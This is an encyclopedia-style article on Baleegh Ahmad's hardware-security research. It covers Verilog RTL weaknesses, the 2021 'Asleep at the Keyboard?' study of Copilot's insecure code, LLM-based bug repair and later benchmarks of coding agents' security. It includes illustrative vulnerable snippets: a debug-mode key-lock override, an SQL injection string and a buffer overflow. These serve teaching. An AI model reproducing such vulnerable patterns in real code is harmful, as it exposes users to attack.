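# Baleegh Ahmad: research on hardware security and AI-generated code

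## Ahmad's career and the field he works in

Baleegh Ahmad is a hardware security researcher who did his doctoral work in Ramesh Karri's group at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. He studies security flaws in the code that describes chips, and ways to find and repair them before manufacture. Much of his work uses large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text or code to continue or answer a given input. He is also the second author of *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, a 2021 study of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, written with Hammond Pearce, Benjamin Tan, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Karri. They designed 89 scenarios around known security weaknesses, had Copilot complete them, and judged about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable. Eighteen of the scenarios concerned chip designs instead of software, and chip designs became the main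 subject of the papers Ahmad later led.

### How code describes a chip

Digital chips begin as text. An engineer writes a description in a hardware description language, of which Verilog is one of the most widely used, and software translates it into a circuit of logic gates. The engineer usually works at the register-transfer level (RTL), describing the chip as registers and the logic that moves data between them. A register is a small store that keeps a value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. A minimal Verilog module for a register that holds a secret key could look like this:

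```verilog
module key_register (
  input             clk,
  input             write,
  input             lock,
  input             debug_mode,
  input      [31:0] data_in,
  output reg [31:0] key
);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (write && (!lock || debug_mode))
      key <= data_in;
endmodule
```

The upper half lists the wires that enter and leave the module, and `[31:0]` marks a bundle of 32 wires. The `always` line applies the rule below it at every clock tick. If `write` is on, and either `lock` is off or `debug_mode` is on, the register stores the value on `data_in`. Otherwise it keeps the old key.

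Software that runs when the chip starts would store the key and then turn on the lock, so that no later program can change the key. The flaw is the last part of the condition, which lets anyone who can put the chip into debug mode overwrite the key while the lock is on. Engineers use this mode to inspect a chip from outside. An attacker who substitutes their own key can then read whatever the chip encrypts with it. Hardware security researchers call signals such as `key` and `lock` security assets, because their exposure or alteration would harm security.

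Real designs are far larger. A system-on-chip (SoC) combines a processor with memory, peripherals and often security modules on one chip. In *LASHED*, Ahmad, Pearce and colleagues (2025) counted 359 modules and about 171,000 lines of code in OpenTitan, an open-source SoC for security functions. A reviewer can spot the faulty condition in a module of a dozen lines, but nobody can exhaustively search a design that large.

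While the design is still text, a designer can fix the flaw by deleting `|| debug_mode`. The repair gets more expensive as the design progresses, and Ahmad, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave this rising cost in *Don't CWEAT It* as their reason for checking RTL code while designers are still writing it. Jason Blocklove, a doctoral candidate in Karri's department, says on NYU Tandon School of Engineering's faculty page *Ramesh Karri* that nobody can fix anything in a finished chip without replacing the component. A chip maker may therefore have to recall a product for the kind of flaw that a software company could fix with an update.

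### Naming weaknesses and looking for them

Most researchers take their shared terms for such flaws from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of security weakness in software and hardware. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, maintains it. CWE-89, for example, is SQL injection, where text a user types ends up as part of a database command. MITRE added hardware weaknesses in 2020, and Ahmad and colleagues counted 96 of them in 2022. The flaw in the key register above is CWE-1234, "Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks".

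A CWE number identifies a type of weakness. Whether an attacker could exploit a particular instance depends on the rest of the system and on what access the attacker has. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* therefore assesses only whether a piece of code contains the weakness, not whether an attacker could exploit it.

Engineers usually check a design by simulating it. They write a test bench, a program that feeds inputs into the simulated design and compares the outputs with the expected ones. For the key register, an obvious test would write a key with the lock off, switch the lock on, try to write again and confirm that nothing changed. The faulty module passes this test because debug mode stays off throughout. Only a test that switches on `write`, `lock` and `debug_mode` together exposes the flaw, and an engineer who thought of that test would probably not have made the mistake. Simulation also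 requires a design complete enough to run.

Static analysis tools examine the text and structure of code without running it. They usually turn the code into a syntax tree, which records which expressions sit inside which statements, and then search the tree for patterns. For CWE-1234, the pattern could be a condition that joins a lock signal and a debug signal with a logical operator, which is roughly how the scanner in *Don't CWEAT It* works. Such a tool needs no test bench and can flag the key register in a half-finished design. But it produces false alarms, because the code of one module doesn't show whether the designer intended the override or whether a password elsewhere on the chip protects debug mode.

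A linter is a static analysis tool that flags suspicious patterns, such as a 32-bit value assigned to a 16-bit signal. The name comes from Lint, a 1978 program for checking C code. Hardware linters have long been sold commercially, but they mostly look for functional and structural faults. A module can meet its specification and still be insecure. This gap motivated Ahmad's first paper as lead author.

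Another option is to write an assertion, a formal statement of how the design must behave, such as that `key` never changes while `lock` is on. A formal verification tool then tries to prove the assertion for all possible inputs or find a counterexample. For the key register, it would find the debug-mode case. But someone must first know which signals are assets and which rule protects them, and early in a project the designers often haven't written this down.

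LLMs are attractive here because they can use the same signal names, comments and general descriptions of weaknesses that a human reviewer would. But they do not verify their own output. Given a prompt, which is text or unfinished code to complete or act on, a code model generates the continuation that its training makes most likely, and that code may not be secure. Ahmad and colleagues therefore combined an LLM with linters and formal tools in LASHED.

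### Collaborators and papers

Karri is a professor and chair of electrical and computer engineering at NYU Tandon. He co-founded the NYU Center for Cybersecurity in 2009 and co-directed it from 2016 to 2024. His group studies attacks as well as defences. In a separate study, Blocklove, Pearce and Karri showed that LLMs help even novices hide malicious changes in chip designs.

Four other people have co-written more than one paper with Ahmad. Pearce, a former research assistant professor at NYU Tandon who is now a senior lecturer at UNSW Sydney, led the Copilot study and the group's first study of automatic repair. Tan, who moved from NYU to the University of Calgary, is the last author of *Don't CWEAT It* and LASHED, a position usually held by a senior researcher. Dolan-Gavitt, of NYU Tandon, co-wrote the Copilot study, the first repair study and the papers on generating Verilog, but none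 of the papers Ahmad led. Shailja Thakur, who began a postdoctoral fellowship in 2022, led the work on models that write Verilog and is second author of Ahmad's paper on hardware repair.

The order of names matters for deciding whose work is whose, since the first author of a computer science paper has normally done the largest share of it. The bibliography page dblp's *Baleegh Ahmad* gives the order for everything up to October 2024. Ahmad is first author of these papers, dated by their first release:

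- *Don't CWEAT It* (September 2022), on scanners that search Verilog code for five hardware CWEs
- *Fixing Hardware Security Bugs with Large Language Models* (February 2023), which came out in a journal in 2024 as *On Hardware Security Bug Code Fixes by Prompting Large Language Models*
- *FLAG* (June 2023), on using an LLM to pick out anomalous lines of code
- *LASHED* (April 2025), on combining LLMs with static analysis

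Others led these:

- *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (August 2021, Pearce), the Copilot study
- *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models* (December 2021, Pearce), on whether LLMs can repair security bugs without training for that task
- *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation* (December 2022, Thakur) and its successor *VeriGen* (August 2023, Thakur), on training a model to write Verilog
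- *MARVEL* (2025, Luca Collini), on LLM agents that search an SoC for flaws

The 40% figure for Copilot comes from a team that Pearce led. Ahmad's own line of research is in the first list, and three of the four papers there deal specifically with hardware.

### Hack@DAC

Ahmad also competed in Hack@DAC, a contest to find hardware flaws that runs with the Design Automation Conference, a yearly meeting on chip design. The organisers, from Intel, the design-software company Synopsys and several universities, give every team the same "buggy SoC", a realistic design to which they have added flaws modelled on problems in real products. SIGDA's *2023 Hardware Security Challenge Contest @ Design and Automation Conference (HACK@DAC)* (2023) describes two rounds for that year's contest. The best teams from a qualifying round go on to a live round, where they have 48 hours to find and exploit as many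 flaws as they can. Teams earn points for each correctly identified flaw and a bonus for clever automation.

In December 2021 Ahmad won the contest with Tan, Abdul Khader Thalakkattu Moosa of NYU and Wei-Kai Liu of Duke University, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Hacking Competition Winners Share Tips on Teamwork and Strategy* (2022). Animesh Chowdhury, another NYU doctoral candidate, came third competing alone. In 2023 Tan advised the second-place team, and Pearce advised one of the two third-place teams.

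After the 2021 contest, Ahmad, Chowdhury and Orlando Arias of the second-placed University of Florida team gave an interview on an Intel podcast. Ahmad said his team first assigned each member different peripherals of the chip, which worked for a while, until they noticed that "everything is connected to everything". They then divided the work by method, with Moosa writing exploits as a user of the system would and Ahmad working on automated ones. The team shared one virtual machine, so one member slept while another ran simulations. The live round also included formal verification tools, which Ahmad had never used and the team took some time to learn. A formal verification tool later became one of the main parts of LASHED.

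Ahmad told the interviewer he thought the organisers had made some of the planted flaws easy on purpose, but that the flaws did represent mistakes designers make. Participants in earlier editions had found similar flaws that nobody had planted in the open-source processor core, including incomplete assignments and wrong password checks. He advised designers to check repeatedly that access bits and register lock bits are set correctly, since most of the flaws his team found were in assignments and access controls.

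One flaw in the 2021 contest design was a weak password check. The chip's debug port was supposed to compare a long secret with the user's input, but the code filled 60 bytes of the input with zeros and took only the last 32 bits from the user. That left about 4.3 billion possible passwords, few enough for a computer to try them all.

Ahmad and his co-authors later used the 2021 contest design as test material for both *Don't CWEAT It* and LASHED. The design is suitable because researchers already know of real flaws in it, and most open-source chips have no such list of known flaws. However, Ahmad had searched this design, or a close variant of it, by hand before he evaluated any tool on it, so results on other chips are better evidence of how the tools perform on unfamiliar code. LLMs have since become a concern for the contests themselves. *AttackonCTF* (2026), a paper on defending hardware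 security competition benchmarks in the age of LLMs, cites LASHED.

The podcast did not cover AI, so Ahmad's views on code from language models are on record only in papers he co-wrote, and readers cannot tell which author a given opinion came from.

### Awards, dissertation and present position

Other researchers led the papers of Ahmad's that received awards or nominations. VeriGen won the 2025 best paper award from *ACM Transactions on Design Automation of Electronic Systems*, and Thakur also lists a best paper nomination for the earlier Verilog benchmark at the 2023 DATE conference. Karri's faculty page lists a nomination at the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy without naming the paper, but the Copilot study appeared at that conference. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) republished the study in the research highlights section of the February 2025 *Communications of the ACM*.

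The 2025 dissertation *Detection and Repair of Defects in Register Transfer Level Code* closely matches Ahmad's work. Its abstract describes scanners that look for general CWEs instead of design-specific problems, security-focused linters, and LLMs that detect and repair bugs in RTL code, all without a full testing framework. The papers he led between 2022 and 2025 cover the same subjects. However, the library record does not name the author, and the similarity is not enough to attribute the dissertation to him, particularly because several doctoral students in his group worked on related problems.

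The date of his degree is uncertain for the same reason. The NYU Center for Cybersecurity called him a Ph.D. candidate in June 2022, and LASHED still listed NYU Tandon as his affiliation in April 2025. Neither source reliably indicates his position at the end of 2026.

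## The 2021 study of GitHub Copilot's security

GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. As a programmer typed, Copilot uploaded part of the file and suggested continuations generated by a descendant of Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public GitHub code. Nobody had vetted that code for security. According to NYU Tandon's *Award-winning Tandon researchers are exposing the flaws underwriting AI-generated code*, Pearce joined the waiting list within an hour, tried the tool on personal projects and after a few days noticed bugs and possible security flaws in its suggestions. OpenAI had briefly checked Codex's output for weak cryptographic settings but not for other security flaws. Pearce, Ahmad and three colleagues set out to measure how common such flaws were. Their paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

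### How the team tested Copilot

For the main part of *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, the team started from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. They dropped seven, mostly because nobody could recognise them from a single source file, and prepared three short, unfinished programs for each of the other 18. None of the programs contained the weakness at the start, but each stopped where a naive but working continuation could introduce it. One, for example, called for a web page that pings an address supplied by the user to see whether it responds. The easy solution pastes the address into a system command, so a malicious user can add a second command after it.

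The team asked Copilot for 25 completions of each program. A script repaired trivial errors such as a missing brace, and the team then discarded duplicates and anything that did not compile. They checked most of the remaining software with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, which turns a program into a graph of its contents and structure and runs queries on it. A query can check, for example, whether text from a web request reaches a database command unprotected. The team checked programs by hand for weaknesses that CodeQL could not assess, and did the same for all the Verilog.

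The researchers checked each program only for the weakness that its scenario targeted, although many had other flaws. They also counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely contained that weakness. For example, if Copilot assembled an unsafe database command but stopped before running it, they counted the program as safe. Both choices lowered the share of programs counted as vulnerable.

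### Results

| Part of the study | Scenarios | Valid programs | Vulnerable | Scenarios with a vulnerable top suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software weaknesses, C | 25 | 513 | 258 (50%) | 13 |
| Software weaknesses, Python | 29 | 571 | 219 (38%) | 11 |
| Variants of one SQL prompt, Python | 17 | 407 | 152 (37%) | 4 |
| Hardware weaknesses, Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 (28%) | 7 |
| All | 89 | 1,689 | 685 (about 40%) | 35 |

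The paper reports the overall share as 40.73%, which does not quite match its counts. The last column matters because Copilot showed its highest-scoring suggestion by default, and a novice may simply accept it.

The rates varied widely between weaknesses. In the three scenarios on cross-site scripting, where a web page displays a user's text without neutralising any code in it, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. For path traversal, where a user can reach files outside the permitted folder, the share was 60%, and all three top suggestions were vulnerable. C programs should check that a request for memory succeeded before using the memory, but 58 of 66 completions in the scenarios on this weakness did not. Copilot also suggested MD5, an obsolete way to scramble stored passwords. The team attributed this to Copilot reproducing old code that stays on GitHub after good practice has changed.

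One of the C scenarios produced three random numbers and asked Copilot to convert them to text. The top suggestion, cut down here to a single number, worked like this:

```c
float a = (float)rand();
char text[32];
sprintf(text, "%f", a);
```

The second line reserves a buffer of 32 characters, and the third writes the number into it in decimal. The largest values of type `float` need 47 characters, plus one to mark the end. Such a value would overflow the buffer and overwrite adjacent memory, which an attacker can sometimes use to run their own code, so CodeQL flagged the program. On the Linux system the team used, however, `rand()` never returns more than 2,147,483,647, which takes only 17 characters here, so this program would not overflow. The weakness becomes dangerous when the number comes from another source, such as a user's input.

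### One SQL prompt in 17 versions

In the second part of the study, the team kept the task fixed and varied its surroundings. The prompt was an unfinished web application that needed a function to remove an email address from all subscriptions in a database. A programmer can write the central command in an unsafe or a safe way:

```python
# Unsafe: the address becomes part of the command
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

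# Safe: the database receives the address separately
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

With the unsafe version, a visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` instead of an address deletes every subscription, because the condition becomes true for every row.

With the original prompt, 6 of Copilot's 25 completions were vulnerable. The team then added another database function to the same file. None of 18 completions was vulnerable when that function was safe, but 17 of 18 were when it was unsafe. No other change had nearly as large an effect, and the team concluded that existing SQL code was the strongest influence on whether Copilot's own SQL was safe.

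Asking Copilot for secure code did not appear to help. Of 25 completions, 10 were vulnerable when the comment included the words "in a secure manner", and 12 of 25 were vulnerable with a note that someone had fixed an SQL injection flaw. With so few completions, these increases could be due to chance.

When a file named a well-known Python developer as its author, 4 of Copilot's 25 completions were vulnerable, compared with 11 of 24 when it named Pearce. An NYU Tandon article attributed the difference to how much of each person's code Copilot had been trained on, but two names are too few to support that explanation.

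### The Verilog scenarios

The hardware part covered six CWEs, including CWE-1234, in which debug mode overrides a lock. When Copilot had to add only one clause to a nearly complete register, 3 of 21 programs had this flaw. In the two scenarios that required more code, 13 of 21 did.

MITRE had no ranking of hardware weaknesses, so the team picked six they could judge objectively by hand. The overall share of 28% therefore does not show that Copilot was safer in Verilog than in C or Python. Copilot had trouble writing valid Verilog. Out of a possible 450 completions, only 198 were distinct and compiled, and one scenario produced none. Many of the failures used syntax from other languages, especially SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog. The team attributed this mainly to the small amount of Verilog in the training data.

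### How far the 40% figure reaches

The 1,689 programs come from only 89 prompts, 17 of which are versions of the same one. The share of vulnerable programs ranged from none to all depending on the scenario, so a different choice of prompts could have changed the overall share considerably. The team acknowledged that they had too few samples for firm statistical conclusions. They had to request every set of completions by hand, and GitHub limited the number of requests. Because Copilot's output varies over time, they archived and published all the completions.

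*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 29 Python scenarios with a newer Copilot and found 27.25% of the programs vulnerable, against 36.54% in the original. The 2021 paper itself gives 38.35% for Python, but the replication lists one of the original scenarios with 1 vulnerable program instead of 11. GitHub had added a filter for common insecure patterns, but part of the fall comes from the measurement. Four scenarios had relied on custom CodeQL queries that no longer worked, and the replacement queries found nothing. Excluding those four, the vulnerable share fell from 38% in the original to 31% in the replication. One weakness, unsafe loading of YAML data, became more common, rising from 20 of 68 programs to 35 of 57.

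A more basic limit is that the scenarios are artificial. The team built each one around a likely mistake, so the figure estimates how often Copilot made the mistake when the occasion arose, not how much of its everyday output was insecure. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites a test by Siddiq and colleagues on general programming exercises, in which about 2% of Copilot's solutions contained certain CWEs. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (Fu and colleagues, 2023) examined snippets from real projects and found at least one weakness in about 36% of them, according to Majdinasab and colleagues. That is close to 40%, but Fu and colleagues looked for every type of weakness in each snippet, so the two figures measure different things.

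The team also did not check whether the programs worked. A completion that updated a database record when the prompt asked for a deletion could still count as safe. The study therefore does not show how often Copilot produced code that was both usable and secure, which later benchmarks measure directly.

The 2021 study did not include a human baseline. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, took 153 places in real C and C++ projects where a developer had introduced a flaw, removed the code from that point on and let Copilot continue. Copilot repeated the flaw in 51 cases, wrote the developers' later fix in 39 and wrote something else in 63. They concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers. But they had selected only cases in which a person had introduced a flaw, so Copilot could not have done worse.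 A fair comparison would also need places where people had written safe code. They did not check the 63 other answers for different flaws, and Copilot may have seen some of the fixes in training.

### User studies from 2022

Two experiments in 2022 compared programmers with and without an AI assistant. In one, Sandoval and colleagues, including Pearce, Karri and Dolan-Gavitt, gave students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. Among the 58 who produced code for analysis, those with a Codex model made critical security errors at a rate at most 10% higher than those without it. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted.

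Perry, Srivastava and colleagues reached a less favourable result in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). They gave 47 people, mostly students, five short security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. The 33 with an assistant wrote less secure answers than the 14 without one on four of the five tasks, and were on average more confident that their answers were secure. On the SQL task, 36% of those with an assistant wrote code vulnerable to injection. The paper's text gives 7% for those without, but its results table gives 21%, which would be three of the 14. Across all tasks, the effect of having an assistant narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

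The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement. The C task was the only one on which Perry and colleagues found no clear difference, and Sandoval and colleagues tested only C. In both experiments, people used early Codex models and read each suggestion before accepting it, so the results are weak evidence about current agents that write whole features alone.

### Advice to developers and republication

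The 2021 paper recommends that developers stay alert when they use Copilot, and that security tools be used both in training such models and in generating code. The researchers did not advise against Copilot and kept using it themselves, but they worried more about beginners. Dolan-Gavitt told NYU Tandon that for a programmer who gives little attention to security, Copilot "can have a multiplication effect".

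The 2025 reprint of *Asleep at the Keyboard?* in *Communications of the ACM* is shorter but gives the same measurements. It introduces one error, stating that every scenario produced vulnerable code at least once, although its own table lists a web-redirect scenario with no vulnerable programs out of 18. The accompanying commentary, *Unsafe Code Still a Hurdle Copilot Must Clear*, suggests applying the same method to other code models. It also advises developers to follow secure coding standards and to test generated code with static analysis or fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs to provoke failures. It cautions that vulnerability rates in practice may differ from those in synthetic test cases.

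### The security of AI-written code in 2025 and 2026

By the time of the reprint, programmers were moving from single suggestions to coding agents, LLMs that read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Researchers had also begun to test working programs with real attacks instead of relying on static analysis. *BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks, each to write a small web server application. A solution passes only if it works and withstands the benchmark's exploits. The best model at the time passed about 35% of the tasks, and about half of the working programs were exploitable.

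Models have improved on this test. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review from October 2026, reports that the strongest closed models pass 56% to 59% of BaxBench. Among the 13 models compared, those that solved more programming problems also wrote safer code.

Results are much worse on changes to real projects. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced SusVibes, a collection of 186 feature requests that human programmers had originally answered with vulnerable code. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions for 57% of the requests, but only 11.8% were secure, and hints about the vulnerability did not solve the problem. The gap remained in October 2026. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, every leading model's pass rate on SusVibes was 38 to 44 percentage points higher for functional tests than for security tests.

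Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. In each task, an agent must write a function, a whole file or a larger part of a project from a specification that doesn't mention security. The six agents they tested produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks, and the others did so for 16.4% to 24.7%. For every agent, about two thirds or more of the working solutions failed the security tests.

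These figures do not show that AI-written code has become less secure since 2021, because the newer benchmarks count a broken program as a failure, require far more code and test it with attacks. They also concentrate on places where people had already made a mistake, and Wu and colleagues chose to favour difficult cases. Agents almost never prevented weaknesses that depended on a policy missing from the specification, such as who may see which data. A human programmer might also have missed some of these, or might have asked about the policy. Members of Alibaba's Qwen team co-wrote the benchmark, and their model helped write its tests and specifications, but that model ranked in the middle of those tested. The results do show that a working program from a leading agent can't be assumed secure when the task leaves room for a known type of flaw.

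The effect of nearby code, the clearest finding of the 2021 SQL experiment, has also persisted. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in the security of similar code elsewhere. For new web applications, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by an average of only 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was 35.4 points. The agents in the C and C++ tests included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

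Security instructions now help somewhat, unlike the comment in the 2021 prompt. Sun and colleagues found that general security hints and warnings about existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it, while an instruction to follow the project's style increased it. When the researchers asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases.

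## Repairing and writing code with language models, 2021 to 2024

Within months of the Copilot study, the same group tested whether models that write insecure code could also repair it. *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*, by Pearce, Tan and colleagues, dealt mainly with software. It first came out in December 2021 as *Can OpenAI Codex and Other Large Language Models Help Us Fix Security Bugs?*, with Ahmad as third author.

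### Zero-shot repair of software

A model does a task "zero-shot" when it does it without being trained specifically for it. Earlier repair systems had learned from pairs of faulty and corrected code. Pearce and colleagues instead used seven general code models without training them for repair: three versions of Codex, two commercial models from AI21, the open model PolyCoder and a small model the team had trained on C and C++ code.

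These models only continue text, so the team had to present repair as completion. CodeQL first reported the flaw's name and location, and a script then cut the program off at that point. In the most detailed prompts, the script added a comment with the word "BUG", CodeQL's message, the faulty code and the words "FIXED VERSION", which made corrected code a likely continuation. Other prompts left out the faulty code and gave only the name of the flaw, or no hint at all.

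The script put each completion back into the program. Unit tests checked that the program still worked, and a security tool checked that the flaw was gone. A repair had to pass both checks because a model can easily remove a flaw by deleting the feature that contains it. The Copilot study had tested only for security.

| Flawed programs | Number | Patches requested | Patches that passed both checks |
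|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Codex, two types of flaw | 117 | 58,500 | 3,688 (6.3%) |
| Written by the team, seven types of flaw | 7 | 10,000 | 2,796 (28.0%) |
| Real flaws in open-source C libraries | 12 | 19,600 | 982 (5.0%) |

The programs Codex wrote contained either a buffer overflow in C or an SQL injection in Python. Of the patches that compiled, 2.2% of the C patches and 29.6% of the Python patches were correct. Codex had done better when it wrote the same functions from scratch, with 4.4% in C and 93.6% in Python free of the flaw. The faulty code in the prompt may have led it to repeat the mistake, much as unsafe neighbouring code had with Copilot.

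For the seven programs the team wrote, however, more detail helped on average. With the fullest prompt, 52.5% of the patches that compiled were correct, compared with 40.2% when the prompt contained no hint. One program displayed a greeting inside HTML paragraph tags. When the prompt left out the faulty code, the tags appeared nowhere in the file, so the models wrote a safe greeting without them and failed the functional test. The models correctly repaired each of the seven programs at least once.

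The 12 real flaws came from three widely used libraries for image files and XML. Some of the source files had more than 15,000 lines, far more than the models could take in, so the prompts contained little beyond the start of the affected function. The team also told the models where each flaw was, based on where the libraries' developers had fixed it. A patch counted as a repair if the library passed its own tests and the input that had triggered the flaw no longer did so.

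By this standard the models repaired 8 of the 12 flaws, while ExtractFix, a specialised repair tool, repaired 10. Some patches were convincing. For example, where the developers had changed the condition `count >= 4` to `count > 4`, a Codex model wrote `count >= 5`, which is equivalent for whole numbers. But when the team read the 38 passing patches with the highest model confidence, they judged only 14 reasonable or equivalent to the developers' fix. Others stopped the crash but introduced new bugs that the libraries' tests missed. One correct fix from the team's own small model was in its training data, and the larger models may also have been trained on correct fixes.

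Pearce and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet good enough to be really useful in a repair system. The models did best with short, local changes and failed on flaws that needed a lot of new code.

The paper also included two short Verilog designs. One had a security register with no defined value after a reset, and the other had the debug override from the key register example (CWE-1234). The models seemed to do better on these designs with less context. The team attributed this to the designs being so simple that a correct version was more likely than a faulty one.

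### Ahmad's study of ten hardware bugs

In *Fixing Hardware Security Bugs with Large Language Models* (2023), Ahmad, Thakur and colleagues extended this approach to ten Verilog bugs. Four came from MITRE's examples of hardware CWEs. The team planted three more in OpenTitan, including one that made an alarm compare the chip's state with the wrong value. The last three were in the Hack@DAC 2021 design, and the team located them with the scanner from *Don't CWEAT It*. For each bug, the model received the bug's location and up to about 50 lines of the code before it.

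The study used prompts with five levels of help. At the lowest, the prompt marked the faulty code with "BUG" and asked for a fix. Higher levels added a description of the bug, usually based on its CWE, and then instructions for fixing it, written in plain English or something close to pseudo-code. The highest level replaced the instructions with an example of a similar bug and its fix.

The first of the ten bugs is the debug override from the key register. With the signal names from that example, a prompt with a pseudo-code instruction would end like this:

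```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
    // BUG: Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks.
    // if (write && (!lock || debug_mode))
    // Write data if write signal high and lock signal is low
    // FIX:
```

A correct completion is `if (write && !lock)`, without `debug_mode`. The team's software stopped the model at the end of the line and replaced the old condition with the new one. It left the next line, which stores the data, unchanged.

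A repair again had to pass both functional and security tests. The best model, a version of Codex called code-davinci-002, repaired the bug in 20 out of 20 attempts at some settings, even when the prompt described the bug but not the fix.

The team requested 20,000 repairs from four models, and 6,376 of them (31.9%) were correct. The three OpenAI models succeeded in 47.4%, 40.4% and 33.1% of their attempts. CodeGen, an open model with 16 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), succeeded in 6.7%. According to the abstract, an ensemble of models repaired all ten bugs, but each of the OpenAI models also repaired all ten on its own. The standard was low, since one correct repair in 500 attempts was enough.

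With the best settings for each bug, all 20 attempts were correct for nine bugs, and 17 of 20 were correct for the tenth. But the team picked these settings after seeing the results, so a designer with a new bug would not know which to use. With the best single combination of model and settings, 71% of attempts across the ten bugs were correct.

The models did best where signal names made the purpose obvious, such as `grant_access` and `usr_id`. They had more trouble with registers that lacked a reset value, because the repair had to add a reset and reproduce the existing behaviour. The hardest bug was a "done" signal that came too early. The repair was to delete a line without replacing it, which is awkward for a model prompted with "FIX".

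Pseudo-code instructions gave the OpenAI models their best overall results, but these instructions also contained much of the answer. The instruction in the example above states the correct condition in English, so the model mostly had to translate it into Verilog. Still, for four of the ten bugs, at least one model was right in all 20 attempts with no description of the bug.

The tests were thorough only for the four small MITRE designs. In OpenTitan and the contest chip, they covered just the behaviour near the bug, because each simulation of the whole chip took 10 to 15 minutes. To check security in the contest chip, the team reran the scanner and accepted a repair if the warning had gone, so a repair that avoided the scanner's pattern without fixing the bug could have passed. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that firmer claims about repair methods would need more examples.

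These figures are from the 2023 paper. The team released the benchmarks and results for the 2024 journal version as *Artifacts for "On Hardware Security Bug Code Fixes By Querying Large Language Models"* (2023).

### The comparison with CirFix

CirFix, a 2022 tool by Hammad Ahmad, Yu Huang and Westley Weimer, repairs functional bugs in Verilog without an LLM. It repeatedly looks for the part of the design that causes the wrong behaviour and changes it using templates and other predefined operations. It needs the design's correct outputs to check whether a change helps.

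Ahmad and colleagues tested code-davinci-002 on CirFix's own set of 32 bugs, with one attempt per prompt, and judged the answers by hand. Without a description of the bug, the model repaired 17.5 of the 32, while CirFix repaired 16. The half point is for a bug with two wrong numbers, because the model corrected only one. With a description, the model repaired 20. In total, it repaired 23.5 bugs in at least one of the two attempts.

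CirFix had to find each bug but had the correct outputs to work towards, while the team told the LLM where each bug was but did not give it those outputs. A difference of 1.5 bugs out of 32 would be small even if both methods had the same task and information. The result suggests that an LLM can often repair a bug without reference outputs once someone has located it, which is useful early in a project, when those outputs may not exist. But these were functional bugs, so the comparison gives little information about security repairs.

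### Training models to write Verilog

Copilot had often failed to produce valid Verilog, and the team had blamed the small amount of Verilog in its training data. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation*, Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on more Verilog would help. They collected about 50,000 Verilog files from GitHub, some 300 MB after removing duplicates and very large files. They also extracted text from 70 textbooks, which brought the total to 400 MB.

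The team fine-tuned five existing models by continuing their training on this material, which takes far less computation than training from scratch. For the largest model, CodeGen-16B, one pass through the data took six days on three graphics processors.

The test consisted of 17 problems, from a plain wire to circuits that recognise a sequence of inputs. Each had three prompts with different amounts of detail and a test bench to check the result. A typical failure was a counter that should have counted from 1 to 12 and started again. The code compiled, but the counter continued to 13.

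Across the models, fine-tuning raised the share of completions that compiled from 11.9% to 64.6%, and the share that also worked from 1.09% to 27.0%. The table shows the share that passed the functional tests, averaged over the three kinds of prompt.

| Problems | CodeGen-16B before fine-tuning | CodeGen-16B after fine-tuning | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (4) | 4.7% | 73.7% | 66.0% |
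| Intermediate (8) | 2.8% | 24.6% | 17.5% |
| Advanced (5) | 0.9% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| Average of the three levels | 2.8% | 41.9% | 35.4% |

In the paper's main result, the fine-tuned open model scored 41.9% and the commercial Codex model scored 35.4%. Both averages give the four basic problems as much total weight as the eight intermediate ones. If every problem counts equally, the scores fall to about 37% and 30%. The team used each model's best temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely text. On two of the problems, none of the fine-tuned model's 540 completions worked.

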